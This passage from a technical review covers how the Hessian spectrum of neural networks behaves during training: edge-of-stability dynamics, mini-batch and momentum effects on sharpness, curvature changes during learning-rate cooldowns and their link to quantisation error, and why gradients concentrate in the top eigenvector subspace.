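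y ← y + η(α − βx²/2)

where α = −∇L · ∇S is the rate at which ordinary progress on the loss raises sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² is the strength of the correction. In the example, α is ½ and β is 1.

Damian and colleagues showed that, apart from these oscillations, gradient descent approximately follows the path it would take if it minimised the loss subject to S ≤ 2/η. The theory explains why sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises, because it assumes that α is positive. It also assumes that only one eigenvalue is at the threshold, whereas several reached it in the full-batch experiments.

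### Why mini-batches keep sharpness lower

When Cohen and colleagues trained their small tanh network with SGD, sharpness reached 2/η with large batches but stayed lower with small ones. With cross-entropy and batches of eight, sharpness fell for most of training. The fall began when training accuracy was only 66 per cent, too early to be the usual late fall.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended self-stabilisation to explain the gap. Sharpness stops rising when x² averages 2α/β. Without noise, x oscillates at this size only if the curvature is at the threshold. Mini-batch noise keeps adding to x², so the curvature must be below the threshold to shrink x by the same amount at each step. If σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector, this balance requires

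2α/β = (1 + ηy)² (2α/β) + η²σ²

For small y, the solution is y = −ηβσ²/(4α). In the two-weight example, noise with σ² = 20 would hold the average curvature at about 19 instead of 20. Halving the batch size doubles σ², which doubles this gap.

Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with measurements on fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. But it cannot hold for arbitrarily small batches, because in the same example σ² = 400 would put the average curvature at zero. The derivation also treats x and y as independent, although each affects the other.

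Instead of explaining the gap, other researchers looked for a quantity that does reach 2/η under SGD. In 2024, Andreyev and Beneventano proposed batch sharpness. For each mini-batch, it takes the batch's own gradient g and Hessian H_B, computes the curvature along the gradient, and averages over batches:

batch sharpness = E[gᵀH_B g / ‖g‖²]

"Edge of Stochastic Stability" reports that for SGD without momentum, batch sharpness (the curvature of a mini-batch's loss along its own gradient, averaged over batches) settles at 2/η. Each step follows the gradient of one mini-batch, so the curvature of that batch's loss determines whether the step overshoots. Small batches tend to have higher curvature than the full data, so the largest eigenvalue of the full-data Hessian can stay below 2/η while batch sharpness is at the threshold.

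Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) added momentum, with coefficient b, in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*. Batch sharpness levelled off at the full-batch threshold, 2(1 + b)/η, with large batches and at 2(1 − b)/η with small ones. For η = 0.1 and b = 0.9, these limits are 38 and 2. Most of each small-batch gradient is noise, and momentum amplifies the noise by adding up past gradients, so the network trains as if its learning rate were η/(1 − b), or 1.0 here. This would explain why more momentum lowered the sharpness peak in the 2018 experiments.

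Because there are two limits, it is hard to say what threshold applied to Ghorbani and colleagues' ResNet-32, which was trained with momentum and batches of 128. Andreyev and colleagues found small-batch behaviour with batches of up to 16 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, and they place much of practical CIFAR-10 training in a broad transition between the two limits. They tested only fairly simple image classifiers with squared loss, and they have not proved that training with momentum becomes unstable when batch sharpness exceeds these values. The main evidence for the limits is that raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size partway through training made the loss spike, after which batch sharpness settled at the new level.

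### What makes sharpness rise

Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rose more in deeper networks and with more training data, and less in wider networks. It also rose more when the task was more complex. When they fitted a network with one hidden layer to 20 points on a polynomial curve, sharpness rose 1.2-fold for a polynomial of degree 3, 3.2-fold for degree 4 and 63.5-fold for degree 5.

Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, reproduced several of these effects in a linear network with one unit per layer. They measure the difficulty of a dataset by

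Q = Σᵢ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the strength of the inputs in their i-th main direction (a singular value of the data matrix) and dᵢ is the part of the labels that this direction must account for. Q is large when the labels depend on directions in which the inputs barely vary, because fitting them takes large weights. For two layers of equal size in the model's sense, they proved that the sharpness after a perfect fit lies between

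(σ₁²√Q + d₁²/√Q)/N and (σ₁²√Q + Σᵢ dᵢ²/√Q)/N

With two examples and two directions of strength 1, and with d₁ = d₂ = 1, the sharpness is 1.4. Reducing the second direction's strength to 0.1 raises Q from 2 to 101 and the sharpness to about 5.1. The large weights needed for the weak direction also make the output more sensitive along the strong direction.

Q increased with the number of examples in two-class subsets of CIFAR-10 and of two other datasets, which may explain why more data leads to more sharpening. The model gives another reason why small batches reduce sharpness. Under SGD, the first layer gradually grows relative to the second, and within a certain range this imbalance lowers the final sharpness. This effect could occur even before the network reaches the threshold, unlike the gap that Liao and colleagues derived. Yoo and colleagues found that the pattern with width that Cohen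 and colleagues saw under cross-entropy may not hold for squared loss.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, compared ten optimisers, including several forms of momentum, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096. They adjusted each learning rate for the total weight the optimiser gives to past gradients, which for ordinary momentum means using η/(1 − b). With this adjustment, the ten sharpness curves nearly coincided before reaching the threshold. This suggests that the early rise depends on the network and data, and that the optimiser determines where it stops.

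They also found that sharpness does not always end above its initial value. At low learning rates it fell and the loss barely improved, possibly only because the runs were too short. Every run had 200,000 steps, so for plain SGD at the lowest rate, 10⁻⁷, the learning rate times the number of steps was 0.02. The normalised VGG in the full-batch experiments needed about 15. At very high rates, the threshold can lie below the initial sharpness, leaving no room for a rise.

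Weight decay slows the rise in sharpness. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected ReLU network at a learning rate of 0.02 with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.02. The limit from the quadratic calculation is 2/η − 0.02 = 99.98, but sharpness settled at about 80. In their model, shrinking the weights can reduce sharpness, and if this effect is strong enough, it cancels progressive sharpening before sharpness reaches the usual threshold. The loss still rose and fell as it does at the edge of stability, so training can be unstable even when sharpness is below 2/η. In convolutional networks, weight decay mainly damped the oscillations, and sharpness stayed close to the usual threshold.

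### What the theory predicts after a learning-rate drop

Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises all these thresholds tenfold. For plain gradient descent, a cut from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 20 to 200. If the old limit was holding sharpness down and α is still positive, sharpness should start to rise, as Cohen and colleagues observed in full-batch runs. Under SGD, the gap below the threshold should also narrow, because its formula is proportional to η. However, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the large eigenvalues shrank after a learning-rate drop.

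That result contradicts the prediction only if sharpness was at the limit and α stayed positive. Cutting the learning rate raises the limit on sharpness but does not itself increase sharpness. With cross-entropy, α could become negative if the network quickly grew more confident after the cut, and sharpness would then fall. Even if sharpness does rise, it may rise slowly, because it increases by ηα per step. In the two-weight example, sharpness would take 36,000 steps to rise from 20 to 200 at the lower learning rate.

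The theory applies only to eigenvalues that reach the threshold, 2/η. With squared loss, the top six eigenvalues that Cohen and colleagues tracked all settled just above it, so the ratio of the first to the sixth was almost 1. With cross-entropy, some settled below it. A high learning rate can therefore compress the outliers into a narrow range, and a drop in the learning rate lets them spread out again. The threshold does not constrain the bulk in this way. At a learning rate of 0.1 the threshold is 20, so an eigenvalue of 0.01 could grow a thousandfold and still be only half the threshold.

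## Experiments that lower the learning rate during training

In most experiments that lower the learning rate partway through training, curvature rises afterwards, as expected from the stability threshold. However, the earliest measurement of a full spectrum around a learning-rate drop gave the opposite result. The experiments differ in several ways, and only some of the possible explanations for the disagreement can be ruled out so far.

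### A drop that shrank the whole spectrum

In 2017, Jastrzębski and colleagues hypothesised that lower learning rates lead to sharper minima. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this within a single run of ResNet-32 by measuring the spectrum just before and just after step 40,000, when they cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01. If the hypothesis were correct, the eigenvalues would become more extreme after the drop.

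After the learning rate was lowered, the large eigenvalues of the Hessian shrank substantially. The spectral density fell at every value except in a tiny interval around zero, where it must have risen because the area under the curve is always 1. The spectrum was stable both before and after the drop in learning rate, so the change was not temporary. The researchers found this very surprising, because the common intuition was that small steps let the weights enter narrow crevices that large steps jump over, which would make the large eigenvalues grow.

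The published evidence comes from one learning-rate drop in one network. The researchers say VGG networks gave the same results, but that may not include the effect of the drop, because the only VGG schedule they describe has no drop. They also cut the rate at steps 60,000 and 80,000 but show no spectra from around those cuts. They also don't report the training loss at the two checkpoints they compared.

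### The opposite result with full-batch training

Cohen and colleagues ran a similar experiment without mini-batch noise in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained at a learning rate of 0.01 until sharpness levelled off at the threshold of 200. At step 6,000 they cut the rate by a third, which raised the threshold to 300. Sharpness immediately began to rise and kept rising until it reached the new threshold. They repeated the experiment on other architectures.

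Sharpness had been level until the cut, which is good evidence that the cut caused the rise. But a cut of a third is much milder than a tenfold one, and training on the full dataset removes the noise present in ordinary training.

### One language model, six cooldowns

Developers of language models often hold the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end, in a phase called the cooldown. This schedule is called warmup-stable-decay. It is well suited to studying how lowering the learning rate affects the Hessian spectrum, because researchers can start a cooldown from any checkpoint and compare it with the same run continued at the constant rate.

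Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, used this design on a transformer with 160 million weights. They trained it on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web text with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. The peak learning rate was 0.003, and each batch held about half a million tokens. In addition to the cooldown at the end of the run, they ran five shorter cooldowns, at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens. All of them lowered the learning rate to zero.

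They tracked sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) by power iteration and the trace by Hutchinson's estimator, and at some checkpoints they also computed the 25 largest eigenvalues. Sharpness surged in every cooldown, and all 25 eigenvalues grew. Sharpness also rose briefly early in the constant-rate phase, but the other 24 eigenvalues stayed low then. The trace stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly as the rate fell.

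This is the strongest evidence for a rise in an ordinary mini-batch run, because each cooldown shares its history and data source with the constant-rate run it branched from. The surge appeared after both 12 billion and 100 billion tokens, so the amount of training does not explain it either.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used the loss on only 100 held-out sequences of 2,048 tokens. Such a small sample probably inflates the top eigenvalues, although it would do so at every checkpoint. They also measured only the top 25 eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues found a head of about 8,000 large eigenvalues in a model of similar size, so the top 25 may be only the most extreme outliers. The rise in the trace does not show whether the bulk of the spectrum moved as well.

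In another set of runs, the peak learning rate varied but the final learning rate was always zero. Higher peaks led to lower sharpness and a smaller Hessian trace at the end of training. The final learning rate cannot explain these differences, so the final curvature must also depend on the path the weights took.

### The same rise in a small image network

Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, asked whether the behaviour is specific to transformers. They trained a language model with about 160 million weights on 3 billion tokens, and a four-layer convolutional network with 334,000 weights on CIFAR-10. Both runs used AdamW and lowered the learning rate to zero over the last part of training, 20 per cent for the language model and 35 per cent for the image network. Sharpness tended to rise during this cooldown in both networks.

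The image network is the relevant comparison for ResNet-32 because both were trained on the same dataset. Belloni and colleagues stopped training the image network after about 50 epochs, before it could classify every training image correctly. They wanted to mimic language models, which are rarely trained on the same text twice and so never get close to zero loss.

### Quantisation error in released models

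Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured curvature to explain a practical problem. Quantisation stores a trained model's weights with fewer bits, often three or four each, which saves memory but slightly changes every weight. If the change is δ and the gradient is close to zero, the loss rises by about

½ δᵀHδ

For random weight changes with variance s² per weight, the second-order increase in loss averages ½s² × trace(H), so doubling the trace doubles the average increase. Quantisation methods choose their rounding to limit this increase, so the trace is only a rough guide to how much they raise the loss.

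The researchers quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion weights and runs of up to 15 trillion tokens, and recorded the resulting relative rise in loss, or quantisation error. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, this error rose quickly at the start of training, stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and then climbed far above its earlier values when the learning rate fell. In the four OLMo 2 models, it rose gradually during a slow learning-rate decay and sharply during the short, steep decay that followed.

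These released models are weaker evidence about the learning rate than the 160-million-weight runs. The OLMo 2 developers switched to higher-quality data for the steep decay, so the data and the learning rate changed together. Other factors also affect quantisation error. In Amber, a model with 7 billion weights, the error jumped after a brief spike in the loss, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues could not identify the cause. In their own runs, however, the error surged in each cooldown and ended at a similar level regardless of the number of training tokens. It followed a path very similar to the trace's.

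### Adding noise to released checkpoints

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) used a substitute for Hessian eigenvalues that is practical to compute for models with billions of weights. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to every weight and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

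They call this estimated sharpness, but for small noise it is closer to a trace. To second order, the divergence is ½εᵀGε, where ε is the noise vector and G is computed on the text used for the test. Its average over the noise is ½σ² × trace(G), where σ is the noise's standard deviation. The remainder term R does not contribute. In a model with 14 million weights, small enough to compute the top Hessian eigenvalue directly, that eigenvalue and estimated sharpness followed each other closely through training. This supports using estimated sharpness to track the eigenvalue, though the agreement may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

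Across released checkpoints of five language models, the estimate grew as the learning rate fell. For SmolLM3 and the open 8-billion-weight model Apertus, it stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply during the cooldown.

Rofin and colleagues also tried to test directly whether lowering the learning rate raises sharpness. They trained two copies of a late SmolLM3 checkpoint from the constant-rate phase for another 2,000 steps, keeping the original rate in one and lowering it to zero over the last 1,000 steps in the other. The two sharpness curves were similar, and sharpness if anything fell slightly. The researchers suspect that switching to a different dataset disturbed the result, or that the run was too short. The second explanation is plausible, since the decay covered about 2 billion tokens, while SmolLM3's own decay covered roughly a trillion. The result still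 shows that lowering the learning rate to zero does not immediately produce high curvature.

### Shorter decay phases

If the decay phase makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, shortening it should reduce that sensitivity. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens and varied the length of the final decay, which lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. Decaying over the last 20 per cent of training gave the lowest loss. But when they trained the models further on code, the shortest decay they tried, 5 per cent, gave the best balance between learning the code and keeping what the models had already learned. After quantisation to four bits, a 10 per cent decay also gave a lower loss than a 20 per cent one.

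This evidence is indirect because Watts and colleagues did not measure the Hessian for different decay lengths. They did measure it for different peak learning rates, and higher peaks gave lower curvature along the direction in which further training moved the weights. They also checked how well ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the weights and H is the Hessian at the original weights, predicts the damage from further training. It usually overestimated the damage, by more in models trained on more text, which suggests that this Hessian poorly predicts the effect of such large changes.

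### What could explain the contraction

These are the four experiments that measured Hessian eigenvalues while the rate fell:

| Study | Network | Optimiser | Change in rate | Large eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | SGD with momentum | Sudden, to a tenth | Shrank |
| Cohen and colleagues | Small tanh network, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | Full-batch gradient descent | Sudden, to two thirds | Grew |
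| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues | 160-million-weight transformer, web text | AdamW | Gradual, to zero | Grew |
| Belloni and colleagues | Four-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | AdamW | Gradual, to zero | Grew |

ResNet-32 is also the only one of these networks with batch normalisation. None of the studies changed these features one at a time, so the explanations below are hypotheses that the published results only partly test.

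A better fit to the training data could explain why the bulk contracted at ResNet-32's learning-rate drop. ResNet-32 passes over the same 50,000 images hundreds of times and can fit them almost perfectly. If the fit improved sharply at the drop, the softmax factor in G and the errors in R would both shrink. Label smoothing limits how far G can fall. If the network gave the correct class of a typical image probability p = 0.7 before the drop, that image's weight in G, p(1 − p), could fall only from 0.21 to about 0.08. Label smoothing sets no such limit on R, and because R's spectrum is nearly symmetric, a fall in R would pull in both sides of the bulk.

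This mechanism is much weaker in a language model. Nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so large errors remain after the cooldown, and neither R nor the softmax factor has to shrink much. Growth in the output derivatives could then outweigh their shrinkage.

The image network of Belloni and colleagues provides a partial test of this hypothesis. Its sharpness rose on CIFAR-10, so images and repeated passes do not by themselves prevent a rise. The full-batch run supports the same conclusion, since its 5,000 images are few enough to memorise. If the hypothesis is right, whether sharpness rises should depend on how much the fit improves at the drop. Neither experiment shows what would have happened if the fit had become nearly perfect at that point. Measuring the two ResNet-32 checkpoints again on test images, where errors remain, would be a simple check. The contraction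 should then be weaker, or even reverse.

Sharpness may need many steps to rise to a higher threshold, so a measurement soon after the drop could miss the increase. This delay can't explain why the eigenvalues shrank, though. It also fits poorly with the schedule, which has 20,000 steps at a rate of 0.01 between the first and second drops. The rate multiplied by the number of steps is 200 for that period, whereas a full-batch VGG finished its whole training at about 15 by the same measure. Ghorbani and colleagues say that the spectrum was stable after the drop, but they don't say how long they followed it.

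**The size of the weights.** In a layer followed by normalisation, smaller weights mean higher curvature, and weight decay links the size of the weights to the learning rate. Let κ be the weight-decay coefficient, and let g be the length of the gradient when the layer's weights w have length 1. Each SGD step adds η²g²/‖w‖² to ‖w‖², and weight decay removes about 2ηκ‖w‖². The two balance when

‖w‖⁴ = ηg²/(2κ)

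A tenfold cut in η therefore lowers the balanced value of ‖w‖² by a factor of √10, about 3.2, and raises the curvature by the same factor. Under AdamW, step length depends little on the gradient, so the balanced ‖w‖² is proportional to η, and the same cut would eventually raise the curvature tenfold. Training approaches these values slowly, especially at a low learning rate.

This effect raises curvature, which is the opposite of the change seen in ResNet-32. Ghorbani and colleagues do not mention weight decay. Without it, the weights in such a layer can only grow, and a lower learning rate slows their growth, which would not easily explain a sudden contraction of the spectrum.

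The size of the weights could account for part of the rise in Hessian eigenvalues in language models, but quantisation error suggests it is not the whole explanation. Quantisation methods scale their rounding to the size of the weights, so halving a layer's weights also halves the rounding errors. If normalisation cancels the change in scale, the loss after quantisation stays the same, however much the raw eigenvalues have grown. Yet quantisation error rose sharply during the cooldowns. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a model with AdamC, a variant of AdamW that produced weights with a different norm and reduced a late rise in the gradient. Its quantisation error was almost identical to that of the model trained with AdamW.

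Sharpness rose in both experiments with AdamW. Adam's stability depends on a rescaled Hessian, so the eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian can grow without making training unstable. But sharpness also rose under plain full-batch gradient descent, so a rise does not require Adam. It is unknown whether mini-batch SGD with momentum prevents the rise, because no study in the table trained the same network with both that optimiser and AdamW. It is also unknown whether ResNet-32's sharpness was at a stability threshold before the drop. If it wasn't, the higher threshold that came with the lower learning rate would have had no direct effect on sharpness.

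**Full spectrum or top eigenvalues.** The ResNet-32 and language-model results conflict even if only the largest eigenvalues are compared. In ResNet-32, the outliers contracted along with the bulk, and Lanczos locates outliers well. No one has closely compared the full spectra of language models before and after a cooldown, so most of the bulk could contract while the top 25 eigenvalues grow. If so, the two results would disagree only about the outliers.

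The improved fit to the training data is the most convincing of these explanations, because it predicts that positive and negative eigenvalues both shrink towards zero, and it may also explain why language models behave differently. The cleanest test would be to train ResNet-32 with SGD, split the run at step 40,000 into one branch with the learning-rate drop and one without, and record G, R and the weight norms separately in each branch.

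### Why the loss falls so quickly

The loss usually falls soon after the rate does, and this does not require any change in curvature. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, let the gradient noise have variance σ². On a quadratic loss the weights settle into a random oscillation around the minimum, and the average excess loss from it is

ησ² / (2(2 − ηλ))

At λ = 10, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the excess 19-fold, from 0.05σ² to about 0.0026σ². After the cut, each step multiplies the old displacement by 0.9, so about 20 steps remove nearly all of the old excess. Along a flat direction with λ = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.9999 and this takes about 20,000 steps. The quick fall therefore comes from the steep directions. The Hessian of a quadratic loss is the same everywhere, so the cut would not change the spectrum.

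Belloni and colleagues describe a picture of this kind that Wen and colleagues proposed for language models, in which the loss surface is a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides while drifting downstream, and when the rate falls, they sink to the floor. Belloni and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between checkpoints. Between two checkpoints late in the constant-rate phase, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between opposite sides of a valley. Along the line from the start of the cooldown to its end, the loss fell steadily. The loss curves had the same shapes for the image network and the language model.

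Batch-size experiments support the view that less noise lowers the loss. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained transformers and, at the same point in training, either divided the learning rate by 16 or multiplied the batch size by 16. The loss curves were nearly identical. Dividing the rate by four and multiplying the batch size by four gave the same curve again, but dividing only the rate by four did not. A larger batch reduces the noise without changing the full-batch threshold, 2/η, so the fall in loss does not depend on raising that threshold.

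Once the oscillation shrinks, the weights can move to a region with different curvature, which is a separate process. In the self-stabilisation theory of Damian and colleagues, oscillation along the top eigenvector pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, so sharpness can rise again when the oscillation weakens.

Zhou and colleagues offer a different mechanism, in which noise affects which basin of the loss surface the weights end up in. In their model, training favours the basin with the lowest value of

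F = L + (τ/2) log det H

where L is the loss at the bottom of the basin and τ is a noise level proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose one basin has a loss 0.02 higher than another, but its log det H is lower by 10, which makes it flatter. The flatter basin wins if τ is above 0.004, and the deeper one wins if τ is below it. Lowering the rate can therefore favour a sharper basin.

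The formula describes where training would settle after unlimited time, in the limit of very small steps. Zhou and colleagues did not measure the Hessian during a decay. Belloni and colleagues found that the loss falls steadily along the line from the start to the end of a cooldown. The absence of a barrier between basins on this line also suggests that training moves gradually within one connected region.

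Averaging the weights can help separate the two processes, because it cancels much of the oscillation without lowering the learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged five checkpoints, 500 steps apart, from a run at a constant rate. The averaged model had a lower loss than the individual checkpoints but a higher loss than the models after a cooldown. After quantisation to three bits, though, it matched or beat the cooldown models. The paper also reports that averaging led to flatter minima. Removing oscillation thus gave part of the benefit of a cooldown without the increase in sensitivity.

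Watts and colleagues reduced the sensitivity during the decay. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights to steer training away from steep regions. They applied it to the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model for a final 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell. The model scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, against 43.2 with the standard optimiser, but lost 40 per cent less performance when quantised to four bits. A decay can therefore give most of its benefit with a smaller increase in sensitivity than usual.

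## Whether outlier eigenvalues slow training

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that batch normalisation speeds up training by bringing outliers closer to the bulk. In their account, outliers slow training because they require a lower learning rate, so the weights move slowly along the flat directions, and because they concentrate the gradient in the steep directions. Later experiments support the first explanation much better than the second.

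### How one steep direction holds back the rest

In the two-weight example with eigenvalues of 100 and 1, a learning rate of 1/100 removes the steep error in one step but takes 459 steps to reduce the flat error a hundredfold. The best learning rate for this pair, 2/101, shrinks both errors by about 2 per cent a step and still takes 231 steps, about half as many. If the larger eigenvalue were 10 instead of 100, a learning rate of 1/10 would reduce the flat error a hundredfold in 44 steps.

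Since η must stay below 2/λ₁, no stable learning rate can multiply the error in a flat direction by less than

1 − 2λᵢ/λ₁

per step. (Ghorbani and colleagues print this as an upper limit on the remaining error, but for flat directions it is a lower limit.) Only the ratio λᵢ/λ₁ matters, so multiplying every eigenvalue by ten changes nothing once the learning rate is adjusted. The number of outliers makes no difference here either, because one eigenvalue of 100 limits η as much as fifty do.

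Slow progress in flat directions matters only if those directions contribute much to the loss. On a quadratic, the excess loss is ½ Σᵢ λᵢdᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance to the minimum along eigenvector i. If the distances are similar in all directions, each direction's share of the loss is roughly its share of the L1 energy, the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. In a fully trained ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues in a small interval around zero accounted for almost half of this energy. As an invented example, the energy would be split about evenly between ten outliers of 100 and 460,000 eigenvalues of 0.002. At a learning rate of η = 1/100, an error along one of those flat directions would take about 230,000 steps to shrink by a factor of 100.

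The measured share may be inflated. If the researchers integrated the smoothed density, as they did for their ImageNet energies, even eigenvalues of exactly zero would have counted. Their smoothing gives each of these an average magnitude of about 0.0025, so 460,000 of them add up to about 1,160, more than the ten invented outliers do. The sum also treats negative eigenvalues as positive, although the quadratic argument assumes there are none.

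### Gradients that point along the outliers

The gradient's component along eigenvector i is λᵢdᵢ, the eigenvalue times the displacement, so a small displacement in a steep direction can outweigh a large one in a flat direction. Ghorbani and colleagues found that after 9,000 steps of training ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, almost 99 per cent of the energy of the mini-batch gradients (their average squared length) lay in a few directions, which were nearly the same as the outlier directions of the Hessian. The full-data gradient also lay almost entirely within the span of the top ten Hessian eigenvectors. With batch normalisation, the gradients were much less concentrated.

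They then compared the gradient with the straight line from the current weights to the final ones. Without batch normalisation, the gradient was almost perpendicular to this line throughout training. With it, the gradient pointed noticeably more along the line. They concluded that the gradient of the unnormalised network is uninformative, since following it hardly brings the weights closer to their final values. However, the final weights are only a stand-in for the minimum, and each network was compared with its own final weights.

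Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, had already reported the concentration and interpreted it more favourably. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lay in the subspace spanned by the top K Hessian eigenvectors, where K is the number of classes. This share started small and quickly rose close to 1. After about 100 steps the subspace changed little, although individual eigenvectors within it sometimes rotated quickly. The subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

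They also used a cheaper measure that needs only one Hessian-vector product:

overlap = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖)

The overlap averaged between 0.86 and 0.99 over the last 1,000 steps in the nine cases they list. It was 0.93 for a convolutional network with dropout, batch normalisation and an extra layer. If every eigenvalue outside the top K were zero, an overlap of 0.93 would mean that at least 86 per cent of the gradient's squared length lay in the top K directions. That is in tension with the much weaker concentration that Ghorbani and colleagues found with batch normalisation. But the overlap is an indirect measure, because a gradient along any single eigenvector has an overlap of 1, even if that direction is flat.

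Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly within the small subspace. For a short enough step, the loss falls by η‖g‖², so a step along only the top directions should lower it nearly as much as a full step. If so, optimisation could be restricted to those few directions in weight space.

### Training with only part of the gradient

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by removing part of each update. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. All three used squared loss, a constant learning rate and batches of 50. They tracked the length of the gradient's projection onto the top subspace, which is spanned by the top K eigenvectors, as a fraction of the gradient's full length. Once a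 moving average of this fraction passed 0.95, they continued training in three ways, with ordinary SGD, with only the part of each update inside the top subspace, and with only the part outside it. They recomputed the eigenvectors at every step.

When updates were confined to the top subspace, the loss stopped falling, and over a long run it rose slowly. When the top-subspace part of each update was removed instead, the loss fell as fast as under ordinary SGD. A fraction of 0.95 leaves about 10 per cent of the gradient's squared length outside the top subspace, and this remainder produced all of the fall in the loss. At the switch, the convolutional network was classifying only about 53 per cent of its training images correctly, and the transformer 69 per cent of its sentences, so the result is not confined to the end of training. Updates confined to the top subspace also failed with cross-entropy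 loss, with VGG11 and with a small ResNet.

*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) also found this in local SGD, where several machines train copies of a network separately and average them from time to time. It reports that keeping only the top-subspace part of the averaged update makes the loss stall or diverge, while the rest of the update sustains training.

Movement along the outliers seems to do little to lower the loss directly, but it helps to keep the network in a region where larger steps are safe. Song and colleagues note that sharpness rose faster when they removed the steep component of the updates and fell when they kept only that component. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw the same in 2018 when they altered updates along the top eigenvector alone. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained without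 the steep component from the first step often diverged early at larger learning rates.

### Why a nearly useless component dominates

Song and colleagues explain their result with a loss of two weights, L = ½(1000x² + y²). SGD picks one of two versions of this loss at random at each step, one with 100xy added and the other with 100xy subtracted. At η = 10⁻⁴, a step is

x ← 0.9x ∓ 0.01y

y ← 0.9999y ∓ 0.01x

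Without noise, the steep weight x would shrink quickly to zero. The random term keeps it fluctuating at about 2.3 per cent of the size of y. Because the curvature along x is 1,000, this small displacement produces a gradient about 23 times as large as the one along y.

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), with 99.9 per cent of its length along x. Yet the flat direction, y, accounts for 71 per cent of the remaining loss, and the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the line to the minimum is only 0.07. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the same pattern in ResNet-32. A noisy step along x alone moves x to 0.004 or 0.014 with equal probability, which raises the average loss in that direction by 6 per cent. The first-order argument of Gur-Ari and colleagues leaves out this noise, which cancels the gradient's progress along x.

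If this explanation is right, the concentration should vanish without noise. When Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the fraction of the gradient in the top subspace dropped quickly from near 1 to near 0. Switching from full-batch gradient descent to SGD brought it back up just as abruptly. The loss and the top eigenvalues changed much more smoothly at both switches. In separate runs at the same learning rate, smaller batches gave more concentrated gradients but similar loss curves.

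The gradient can also point almost entirely along the top eigenvectors without minibatch noise, because the weights oscillate along them when full-batch gradient descent reaches the stability threshold. Updates along only the top eigenvectors failed in this case too, while updates with that component removed worked as well as full updates.

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out how the learning rate controls the gradient's alignment with the steep directions on a quadratic loss with random gradient noise. They measure alignment by the share of the gradient's squared length in those directions. When alignment is low, it tends to fall at learning rates below a critical value and rise at learning rates above it. This critical value depends on the current weights. When alignment is already very close to 1, it falls on average at any learning rate. Alignment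 therefore settles in a range between these regimes, and this range moves towards 1 as the gap between steep and flat eigenvalues widens.

In their simulations, with 500 weights and 50 steep directions, alignment first fell and then rose. A large random initialisation puts the weights far from the minimum in every direction, and the first steps remove the distance along the steep directions. As the rest of the gradient shrinks, the noise in the steep directions comes to dominate.

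They also derived when a projected step lowers the loss. For one direction with eigenvalue λ, distance d from the minimum and gradient noise of variance σ², the expected loss falls only if

η < 2λd² / (λ²d² + σ²)

In the model of Song and colleagues at (0.01, 0.5), this limit is about 0.00008 for x and 0.4 for y. The learning rate of 0.0001 is between these limits, so steps along x raise the loss and steps along y lower it. Once movement along a steep direction has settled into random jitter, the limit for that direction equals the learning rate on average, and progress along it stops.

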